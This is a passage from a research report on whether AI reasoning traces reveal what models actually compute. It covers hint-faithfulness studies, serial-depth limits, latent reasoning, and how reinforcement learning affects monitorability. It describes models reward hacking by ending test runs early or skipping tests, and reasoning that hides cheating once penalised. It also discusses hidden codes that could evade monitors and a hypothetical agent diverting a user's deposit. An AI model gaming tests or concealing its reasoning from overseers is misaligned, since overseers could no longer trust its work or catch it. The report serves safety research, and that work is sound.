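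Results like these alarmed some researchers because so many others had taken the written reasoning at face value. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Of 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did so. The subtitle of a reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), asserts that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

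The research organisation METR, formerly ARC Evals, produced the most useful evidence on this disagreement, with Lanham among the contributors. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it leaves some things out.

METR first found a flaw in the hint tests. The tests count a model as having used the hint if it gets a question wrong without the hint and right with it. But with four options, the model can also get the right answer by guessing. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same 198 questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A model that guessed has no use of the hint to disclose, so some of the apparent unfaithfulness was an artefact of the test.

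METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult math problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then gave the model a clue to the answer, from a set of 131. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. For each model and clue, METR measured how often the model could work out the clue's answer without writing anything. If it almost never could, the clue required written reasoning.

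The researchers also distinguished two standards. Strict faithfulness requires the model to say that it used the clue. Relaxed faithfulness requires only that the reasoning show every major step, even if it misstates where the steps came from. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This meets the relaxed standard but not the strict one, because it shows the whole calculation but misstates the source. If the model writes only that 23 came to it by divine inspiration, it fails both standards.

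METR found the models unreliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues. By the relaxed standard, it found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, and it was not certain that even those were real.

It also had OpenAI's model o3 read the reasoning and judge whether the model that wrote it had used a clue. This detector saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was so simple that the model did not need to reason about it in writing. When a model hasn't really solved a hard problem, its reasoning tends to show pages of failed attempts followed by a sudden answer, which the detector can recognize whether or not the reasoning mentions a clue.

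The detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest runs, which is a practical problem. If an agent misbehaves in 10 runs out of 10,000, a detector with these rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 380 honest runs. Someone would then have to read about 390 chains of thought to find the misbehavior. That is feasible for some uses, and much less work than reading all 10,000.

METR's setting was also artificial. The models usually ignored the clues, so the researchers wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them. The models had no goal that depended on keeping the clue secret. Reasoning with and without clues came from different prompts and problems, which may have made detection easier than it would be in practice.

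### What the 2026 measurements add

Young extended the hint test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights are published so that others can run them. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. This complicates a 2023 finding by Lanham and colleagues that size mattered a great deal, though they measured something else and studied one company's models.

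How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. When a user's suggested answer changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the suggestion 53.9% of the time. So the effect that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce in GPT-4 still occurs in much newer models.

These percentages depend heavily on how the text is judged. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as almost 13 percentage points apart. For suggested answers, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A difference of a few points between two models or two years therefore means very little.

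Whether an overseer can see what influenced an answer also depends on which text they read. Reasoning models write a long working text before the answer, and many products show users only the answer or a summary. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its working text but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A customer who saw only the answer would therefore miss the hint in about two-thirds of cases, and a developer with the working text could find it in most of those.

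The most relevant measurements for agents come from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026), which tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each model received a question on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's own message or in the result of a tool call, as it would if an agent had looked through the user's email. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model had to infer them.

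The researchers then checked whether the answer took the user's side and, if it did, whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Let F be the proportion of answers that follow the preference, and V the proportion of those whose reasoning records the decision. The unrecorded proportion is then

U = F × (1 − V).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records 80% of those decisions, U is 10%. If it records only 30%, U is 35%.

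All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers, seeing the written reasoning detectably helped it only when the preference was in the user's message.

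This weakens the claim that agents would not meet biased prompts, because agents do much of their reading through tools, where the written reasoning was least informative. The results need some caution, however, because each question had two sides, and some of the 43% to 58% of answers that took the user's side overall would have done so anyway. In those cases the model may not have made any decision to side with the user that it could record. The researchers also wrote the tool calls themselves and had the models continue from there, so they did not observe agents at work.

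Planted hints may be unrepresentative of ordinary use, but Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They looked for solutions that rely on a plainly illogical step and present it as sound. People confirmed such a step in 2 of 172 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and in 13 of 69 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 5 of 114 with it. When shown their own solutions, both DeepSeek-R1 and Claude labelled a step as illogical in all of these cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude with extended reasoning also flagged 47 of the other 109 solutions, in which people had confirmed no such step, so its ability to spot an error afterwards is weak evidence that it knew about the error while writing.

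According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Zhao and colleagues corrupted individual steps in the written reasoning and found that corrupted steps stop affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through a chain. The answer is apparently fixed by then, and the remaining text may be checking or presentation. An overseer should therefore focus mostly on the earlier part.

### A small hint and a long plan

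A model can use a hint that states the answer with almost no reasoning. It can take in "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" in a single forward pass, and it has no intermediate results to write down. A long plan is different because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

To divert the user's deposit to someone else's account, the campsite agent would have to find out how the site takes payments, create a second account, change the details at the right moment and deal with the receipt. It would also have to combine these steps with information that arrives over many rounds. An agent that couldn't do all this within single passes would have to write some of its reasoning down, and METR's experiment suggests that such reasoning usually appears in the text.

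METR makes a similar distinction. It expects written reasoning to be a poor guide to simple behaviour, such as flattering a user or marking down a job applicant because of her sex. It expects planned sabotage to be much easier to see, because sabotage takes several steps of reasoning. Overseers can also deliberately make misbehaviour more complicated. For example, a model might tell a lie without any written preparation, but two copies questioned separately would have to arrive at the same lie. Herd's independent reviewers would put a planner in a similar position.

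The 2023 case for safety mainly needed to rule out long hidden plans. Herd's case and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's lower risk estimate both relied on overseers catching dangerous plans in time, which does not require the log to record every influence on every choice. The low percentages in the hint studies therefore do not refute either argument, though people have often cited such figures as if they did.

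But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also made a stronger claim, that language agents are explainable because the reasons a model gives would reliably match what changes its plans. The hint studies count against this. In thousands of cases, a suggestion or a stray piece of information changed the answer, and the stated reasons left it out. Anyone who uses an agent's written reasons to decide whether it treated a job applicant fairly is relying on a match that often failed in these studies. It would be safer to run the agent again with a different name on the application and compare the decisions.

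Small omissions can also add up. A slight unwritten preference for one company's campsites could bring that company thousands of bookings. Comparing many decisions would reveal the preference, but searching the log for a scheme would not.

The evidence about long hidden plans is encouraging but indirect. METR's complex clues took a few steps of arithmetic or decoding, far fewer than sustained deception would need. That probably strengthens the result, since longer reasoning should be harder to do without writing it down. But METR's models had no reason to hide anything, and a model that had learned in training to disguise its reasoning might behave differently.

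What counts as a hint rather than a plan also changes as models improve. METR had to measure separately for each model which clues required written reasoning, because one model may need to work through a clue that another can solve without writing anything out. Lanham and colleagues saw the same pattern with addition, where smaller models needed written steps that larger models could skip.

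## How much thinking fits between one word and the next

A model can skip a written step only if its network can do the same work silently. Critics of the 2023 agents suspected that networks could do most of their work this way, since nobody can watch the thinking inside each call to the model. When the campsite agent writes "Beck Farm has live music, so it is not quiet", it may already have weighed every option and settled on one. Its log would then record the decision but not how the agent reached it. Current models often answer fairly difficult questions correctly even when they have to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

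But a call usually takes many forward passes through the network, one for each token it returns. Only the work within each pass is hidden. The objection therefore depends on how much planning the network can do in one pass, and on whether people can read what carries over from one pass to the next.

### The Translucent Thoughts hypotheses

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, based a hopeful argument on this limit in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023). He proposed three hypotheses:

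1. The first AGIs will have large language models at their core.
2. A single forward pass is not enough to find an effective plan to defeat humanity.
3. The models will solve complex tasks by using English text, for example in chains of thought or in prompts to other models.

"Translucent" is deliberately weaker than "transparent". Roger allowed that training might pack the English with information people can't read, as long as the text did not become completely opaque. He called the hypotheses likely but gave them only about a 20% chance of being true, assuming AGI arrives before 2030. In a forum discussion that December, another researcher gave about a 15% chance to a related idea, that AI will be able to automate research while remaining unable to do any serious goal-directed reasoning in a single pass. Another participant thought this much more likely.

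Roger's reason for the first and third hypotheses was that human text is an unusually rich source of knowledge about how to reason. A model that has learned from it can reason in written English with little further training, but would have to learn a private internal language from scratch, with very little reward along the way. He also thought that picking one token at a time helps a model reason, because it discards noise and commits the model to one line of thought.

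The second hypothesis depended on how deep networks would become. Roger expected that developers would not be able to afford models with much more than 2,000 layers before 2030. He extrapolated from existing models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 80 layers, and estimated that a network with 3,000 trillion weights, far more than any model then had, would have about 2,000 layers. Other ways of fitting the trend gave 1,270 and 1,820 layers, and he called the extrapolation highly speculative.

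Roger then compared these numbers with human thought. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to work out a complicated deception, which is enough time for more than 100,000 firings in a row. If one layer counts as one firing, 2,000 layers correspond to two seconds of thinking, and 100 layers to a tenth of a second. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows how many firings one layer is worth, and he acknowledged that a trained network might use its steps better than a brain does.

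A network might not need to work out a plan if training had already given it one. Roger thought training was unlikely to supply a plan for taking over the world. No group has ever carried one out, so there is no successful example to copy. Training would not build one up gradually either, because an agent gets no reward for completing the first 1% of a takeover. He was less confident about an AI with extraordinary skill at one thing. If it could hack almost anything, it might do enough damage by following the plot of a science-fiction story.

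This argument requires much less of written reasoning than Lanham's proposal did. She wanted the steps to be complete and to cause the answer. Roger thought overseers could do without both properties if the most dangerous tasks were too hard for a single pass. A model might then often give false explanations, and it would set off many false alarms, but it still could not plan a catastrophe without writing down some important part of its reasoning.

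He nevertheless warned that such systems are "not safe by default". Training on human ratings can reward a model for hiding information in its text, because hidden notes give it more steps of reasoning without making the answer longer. Models may also learn such codes from text that other models wrote. The systems would need a monitor that could follow thousands of model instances writing to each other and almost never miss anything. Roger's example was an agent that starts by producing one deceptive plan an hour. At that rate, it would produce 87,600 over ten years, and a monitor that missed one plan in a million would have about an 8% chance of missing at least one. If developers could learn enough from each detected plan to make the wait for the next one 1% longer, that chance would drop to about 0.06%.

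### Counting the steps

The limit Roger relied on follows from how information moves through a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. A transformer has L layers. At each position in the text, a layer uses results from the layer below, at that position and at earlier ones. No information flows from a higher layer to a lower one.

Let d(ℓ, t) be the longest chain of dependent steps behind the result at layer ℓ and position t, counting one step per layer. Then

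d(ℓ, t) = 1 + the largest value of d(ℓ − 1, s) for any position s up to t.

If people supplied all the text, no steps have happened below the first layer, so d(0, t) = 0 for every t. The first layer is then one step deep, the second two, and the top layer L. These depths don't depend on the prompt's length, so a 50,000-word prompt gives the network far more to work on but not a longer chain of steps.

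Writing tokens lets the model carry out a longer chain of steps. The choice of token depends on the top layer, and the token then enters the network at the bottom, so the next pass starts from a result that already took L steps to compute. That pass ends 2L steps deep, and the one after it 3L. By the time the model has written T tokens, the chain can be L × T steps long.

A network with 100 layers can do at most 100 dependent steps before it has to write a token. Over 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, it can do up to 100,000. This is an overestimate, because many of those tokens are words like "the" that contribute nothing. If one token in ten helps, the figure is 10,000, still a hundred times the limit for a single token.

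Later passes of the network can look up internal results from earlier positions, so an unwritten conclusion can persist for pages. But a pass can use such a result only in a layer above the one that produced it. Because the number of layers is limited, the network can build on unwritten results only so many times before it has to write something down.

A written token also carries little information. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536, while the network's internal state at each position consists of thousands of numbers. To extend the chain, the network has to pass some of what it has computed through the written tokens.

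### What the theory leaves open

Counting layers is a crude measure because layers can do different amounts of work. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) replaces the layer count with a measure from the theory of computation. It treats the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations between one readable point and the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing as the network.

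The shallowest circuit is usually impossible to find, so the researchers calculated upper bounds on its depth for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest model, which has 1 billion weights, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. The bound is therefore only 2.6 times higher for a model 27 times larger.

Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (September 2026), from a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

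depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17)

D is the number of values the network keeps at each position, S is the length of the text in tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. For the 100-layer network, with D = 8,192 and S = 131,072, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. If the same network wrote 1,000 tokens that people couldn't read, the depth would be 8.6 million operations. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems that do a lot of serial reasoning but very little of it opaquely.

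Earlier theoretical results, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise, support the same conclusion. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers writes no intermediate steps, a shallow circuit can compute anything it can. The circuit's depth either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length, depending on technical assumptions. Most computer scientists believe that circuits this shallow cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, such as planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. Each token in a chain of thought makes the circuit deeper, so a transformer that writes out its steps can solve problems that must be worked through one step after another.

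These results describe what happens as problems become arbitrarily large, so they don't show that a network will fail on a plan with five or even fifty steps. They also leave several ways for a network to do a lot within the limit.

One way a network can fit more thinking between one word and the next is to work in parallel. A person needs all day to add a few thousand numbers, but a circuit can add a million in 20 rounds by adding pairs at the same time, so a task that looks long to a person may need few steps in sequence. Similarly, a network might compare hundreds of possible plans in one pass, provided that judging each of them takes few steps.

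A network can also recall an answer instead of working it out. In principle, an enormous table of questions and answers can replace any amount of reasoning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to exclude such tables from their definition. Real networks can't store everything, but they are trained on many accounts of fraud, blackmail and escape, so they may not need to reason their way to a scheme that is common in novels.

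Extra text can help even if it means nothing. A row of dots gives the network more positions to calculate at, although the chain of steps stays just as short because the dots carry no results. When Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023, the model did no better than with no reasoning, but that is weak evidence about models trained to use such text. A hidden code would be more serious, because innocent-looking tokens could then carry results from pass to pass and lengthen the chain to L × T. In the calculations of depth, it is only an assumption that people can understand what the tokens mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a transformer can in principle use a code no reader could detect, and they expect that training a model to do so would eventually work.

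### Two facts and no working

Experiments can show how much of this limited depth a network uses. A common test is a two-hop question, which requires a model to combine two facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. This is easy for models when they write out the steps, but they often fail when they don't, even if they know both facts.

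When a model succeeds, it may be only because "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appeared in the same training articles. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by leaving out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) conclude from this line of work that memory explains much, but not all, of models' success on two-hop questions.

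Balesni and colleagues removed the problem by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

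The models recalled the separate facts well and answered the combined questions when allowed to write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The order in which a network stores its facts might explain this. Since information only moves up through the layers, the network must look up Russ's wife in a lower layer than her birthplace. If the facts were scattered at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50% rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues then forced the right order in Llama by training lower layers on the first fact and higher layers on the second, but this made almost no difference.

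This is only partly good news for overseers, because the same models could combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning when both had appeared in one training document or were both in the prompt. They could also often combine one invented fact with one they already knew. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could name the person who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

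Agents mostly work under the conditions in which silent reasoning succeeded, because their goals, notes and search results share one prompt and the model adds common knowledge from its training. The complete failure on separate invented facts is therefore weak evidence of what an agent can do silently. Balesni and colleagues warn against mistaking a remembered answer for reasoning, or a failure on an artificial task for a real limit. They suggest that researchers would learn more by giving agents realistic tasks and testing whether a monitor catches them misbehaving.

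### Reading the network directly

Some researchers use two-hop tests to infer hidden reasoning from a model's answers, while others have looked for it in the network itself. Anthropic's circuit-tracing studies of 2025 found intermediate steps that a model never wrote down. They also found that a model writing verse could choose a rhyme before it began the line, which is planning, though only a few words ahead.

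Gurnee and colleagues went further in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly examines Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built a tool that translates a network's internal state into a short list of words. At each layer the network holds a long list of numbers, h. The researchers nudged these numbers mathematically and calculated how the change would affect the top layer, at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 varied texts:

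J = average of (change in top layer ÷ change in h)

Applying J to the state at one moment, then converting the result to words as the network usually does, produces a ranking of the words that this state generally makes the model more likely to output. Because J is an average, the ranking can include a concept that the model is processing but isn't about to output.

In one experiment, the model had to copy out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the tool found words like "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, "nine" further up and "seven" above that. In the last layers it found the rest of "crookedly", which the model then wrote, so a person reading the output would not have seen the arithmetic. This is the chain of steps from the derivation above, with each intermediate result one stage higher in the network.

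The tool also showed the model tracking the length of a line of text without being asked to write the count, and thinking about citrus fruit, as instructed, while copying. When models were told to think about a concept, the tool found it in a substantial fraction of trials, more often in larger models. Without that instruction, it almost never did. Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept more likely to appear than saying nothing, similar to what happens when people are told not to think of a white bear.

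A list of words might reflect what the network is doing without playing any part in it, so the researchers also changed the network's state. Asked to think of a sport, the model thought of soccer. When they replaced the component for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They repeated the test across 14 categories, swapping either the part of each concept's representation that their tool could read or the rest of it. The readable part made up only about 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%. With the readable part suppressed, the model could still write fluently, but it struggled with more complicated silent reasoning.

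These results confirm the objection's central point that a model can calculate one thing while writing another, so fluent, innocent text does not rule out hidden reasoning. But the model was following the researchers' instructions to do a two-step calculation, a square and a subtraction, which is far from planning a deception on its own initiative.

They also suggest that hidden reasoning can be partly uncovered. In alignment tests, the tool found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" inside models that had not written them. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". But Gurnee and colleagues call the tool imperfect. It mainly detects ideas that have a single-token name, and it finds little of use in roughly the first third of the network. It also needs the model's internal numbers, which are not in a scaffold's log and are not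 available to a company that rents the model from its developer.

### Whether a harmful plan could stay unwritten

In the experiments, models did about two dependent steps without writing them down, sometimes unreliably. The deposit fraud in the campsite example would take many more, so it probably doesn't fit into a forward pass of today's models, and a plan to disempower humanity certainly looks too long. Models that need written steps for a task have also generally struggled to hide what they are doing from someone reading those steps.

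A network needs very little reasoning for much smaller plans, such as favouring one company's campsites or leaving a known weakness in a program. Roger gave an example of deceptive reasoning that he expected to be too long for one pass. A model would have to conclude that it is probably in training, that behaving well now will protect its long-term goals, that behaving well requires a certain answer, and that this answer begins with a certain word. Models already seem able to make the first of these four inferences silently. Gurnee and colleagues found representations of "fake" and "fictional" inside models during safety tests, and when they removed them, the models sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had not appeared before. The other inferences are common in writing about AI, so a model may be able to recall them instead of working them out. This part of the second hypothesis looks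 weaker than it did in 2023.

A network could also carry out a long scheme with little reasoning in each round if, as one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's readers suggested, it arrived at the same aim afresh every time. Suppose the campsite agent's network is inclined to divert the deposit. In one pass it chooses a command that looks up how the site takes payments. The result goes into the log, and in the next round, opening a second account is the obvious move. Each step takes little reasoning because the log already contains the results of the previous ones. The agent would use the log to carry out the scheme without ever writing down its purpose.

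None of the experiments described in this report tests for this. It would be difficult for the network to do well, because it couldn't prepare for complications that take several steps to foresee. The scaffold helps most here, because its ordinary code would still log every command, whatever reasons the model gave. An overseer who read only those reasons might miss the fraud, but one who also read the commands could question why booking a holiday required a second bank account.

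### How fast the margin is shrinking

The margin has hardly changed when measured by depth. Redwood Research found no significant growth in the depth of open-weight models over recent years, and none of those that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. It can't measure closed models, but it would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep. Developers have added serial reasoning by having models write more rather than by making each pass deeper.

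Some new designs are deeper than their number of layers suggests. The Chinese model Kimi K3 replaces part of the usual mechanism for looking back at earlier text, and Redwood Research considers the resulting increase in depth somewhat concerning. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scores high on Redwood's measure of depth, but Redwood attributes this to a flaw in the measure, which counts long chains of trivial calculations as serious reasoning. Designs that feed a network's unreadable internal state back into its lower layers would remove the limit on how much thinking fits between one word and the next.

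Depth limits how much a model can do in one pass, but models can learn to do more within that limit. Developers can train a model to fold several written steps into one pass, which removes those steps from the text without changing the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models were better at silent tasks, and Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between immediate and written answers to two-hop questions narrows as models grow. So the margin is shrinking in practice even though depth stays almost constant. These studies don't give a rate that anyone could use to predict when a dangerous plan would fit in one pass.

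GPT-6 Astra may be the first important exception to the steady trend in depth. OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning is substantially less informative to a monitor than that of earlier models. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of the cause. Training could also be responsible, and outsiders can't tell which without details of the design. Redwood wants companies to publish their models' depth, which they can calculate before training.

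## What reinforcement learning does to written reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative even when the network's design stays the same. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. This training has made models much better at thinking in writing. It can also change the language they write in, shorten their reasoning or, if developers reward the wrong thing, make what they write stop matching what they do.

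### From a reward to a chain of thought

Suppose a developer trains a model on a maths problem with a known answer. The model attempts the problem many times and writes out its reasoning each time. The attempts differ because software picks each token partly at random. One may set up an equation, another may try small numbers, and a third may guess. A program checks only the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the text of successful attempts becomes more likely and the text of failed ones less likely.

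The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method of this kind for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The method scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same score. If the attempt succeeds, a decisive insight, a pointless detour and a stray Chinese word in an English sentence all become more likely. Over thousands of problems, text that makes no difference to the outcome appears in both successes and failures, so its scores roughly cancel. Text that helps the model reach the answer becomes more common, whether or not a person could follow it.

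DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model called R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it learned to go back and check its work. But people found the text hard to read, and it mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. The reasoning became easier to read, and performance fell slightly. Mixing languages may have helped the model reason, or the extra reward may have competed with the main one. Either way, a developer who cared only about test scores would have left the extra reward out.

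Rewarding a model for writing in one language doesn't make its reasoning faithful, and neither does rewarding it for correct answers. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome rewards and measured how faithful its reasoning was on two sets of questions as training progressed. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% on one set and 41% on the other, relative to its starting level, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite further training.

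### A model that cheated at programming

An overseer can still learn a great deal from reasoning shaped by outcome rewards. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored OpenAI's most advanced model of the time during its training (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but it found two ways to earn the reward without doing the work. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both spread to nearly every training task.

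The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, look for cheating. It caught 60% of the cases when it could see only the agent's commands and final output, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The agent often stated its plan openly. In one case it wrote that a genuine solution would be hard, then considered making the checking function always return "true".

These percentages cover only the two cheats, which were simple enough for the researchers to find afterwards by searching the code for certain words. Nobody knows how many subtler cheats both GPT-4o and the researchers missed. But the monitor found cheats that worked on only one or two tasks, and OpenAI used the monitor's alerts to fix the tasks while training continued.

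With a monitor this good, an obvious next step is to punish the model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model, rewarding it only if its code passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing in its reasoning. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than a model that only had to pass the tests. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. Without the penalty, the same monitor was catching nearly all the cheating by halfway through training.

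Early in training, the penalty was entirely beneficial, but a developer who wanted only that benefit would need to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues could see when the penalty began to do harm because they had built tasks in which software could detect cheating independently. In ordinary training, a developer would see only that the alarms had stopped, which would happen whether the model had become honest or its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

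This result complicates the case for process reward, which Ought and Christiano had preferred to outcome reward. Penalising suspicious reasoning is a form of process reward, and it made the model harder to oversee, as Lanham had warned in 2022 that it might. But the model also received an outcome reward for passing the tests, so it still had an incentive to cheat. Ought wanted to remove that incentive altogether. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about process reward alone, and much stronger evidence about adding it to an outcome reward, which developers of trained agents would probably do.

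Baker and colleagues recommended using the reasoning only for monitoring and not training it directly. They called the expected downside a "monitorability tax", since a company might have to accept a slightly weaker model or a higher computing bill. Some of the pressure to train the reasoning is easy to avoid, though. A company that doesn't want customers to see offensive or dangerous reasoning can show them a summary written by a second model instead of training the first model to avoid such reasoning.

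### Useful but fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argued that reading a model's reasoning is an imperfect but valuable safety measure that developers could easily lose. The paper had about 40 authors, including Fabien Roger, who had proposed the translucent thoughts hypotheses, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

Training on human ratings rewards a model's answers for looking helpful and harmless. An outcome reward doesn't reward the reasoning for looking that way, so the reasoning may reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a model might write such an intention down. It can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and on others it tends to write its thoughts down even though it doesn't need to. An overseer can rely much more on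 the first reason, because even a modest change in training might remove the habit.

They described four ways developers might lose this kind of oversight. Much more outcome-reward training could make the text drift from ordinary English, as had happened in some earlier experiments. Developers could reward the reasoning directly, for example for being short or inoffensive. They could also change it unintentionally, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that improves one can affect the other. Finally, they could adopt new designs that let a model reason at length without words.

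Korbak and colleagues asked companies to measure monitorability, publish the results with each new model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a company could go back to an earlier version of the model. They did not ask for a ban on rewarding the reasoning, because they thought some forms of process reward might improve a model's behaviour enough to outweigh the loss in monitorability.

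### Measuring what a monitor can learn

In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reported the kind of measurements that this position called for. OpenAI counted 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own guess to a medical question, and test whether a monitor can tell that the guess influenced the answer. Others use mathematical problems that people know how to solve only with certain theorems, so the monitor should be able to find one of those theorems in the reasoning. A further group includes programming tasks that cannot be completed honestly, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated.

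Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = share of true cases flagged × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it flags multiplied by the share of honest work it clears. One that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and one that flags half the work at random scores about 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change merely because one model cheats more often than another.

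Guan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also followed two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and for the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a clear dip midway through the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully damaged monitorability at that scale, but stressed that they had studied only two runs. They also expected that length limits would eventually push models towards compressed reasoning.

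Guan and colleagues found that a developer can often replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, losing little ability and gaining a lot of monitorability. This supports Christiano's 2023 argument for weaker models that write out more steps. The smaller model needs more computing power in total, so this is another form of the monitorability tax.

They also checked whether their tests would detect damage. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its score dropped sharply. When they penalised another model only for mentioning three particular topics, the damage showed up in just one of the 13 evaluations. A developer who runs only a few tests could therefore miss the damage from a narrow change. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and a better way to handle tests in which the change to the prompt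 has little effect (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

### Training on the reasoning by accident

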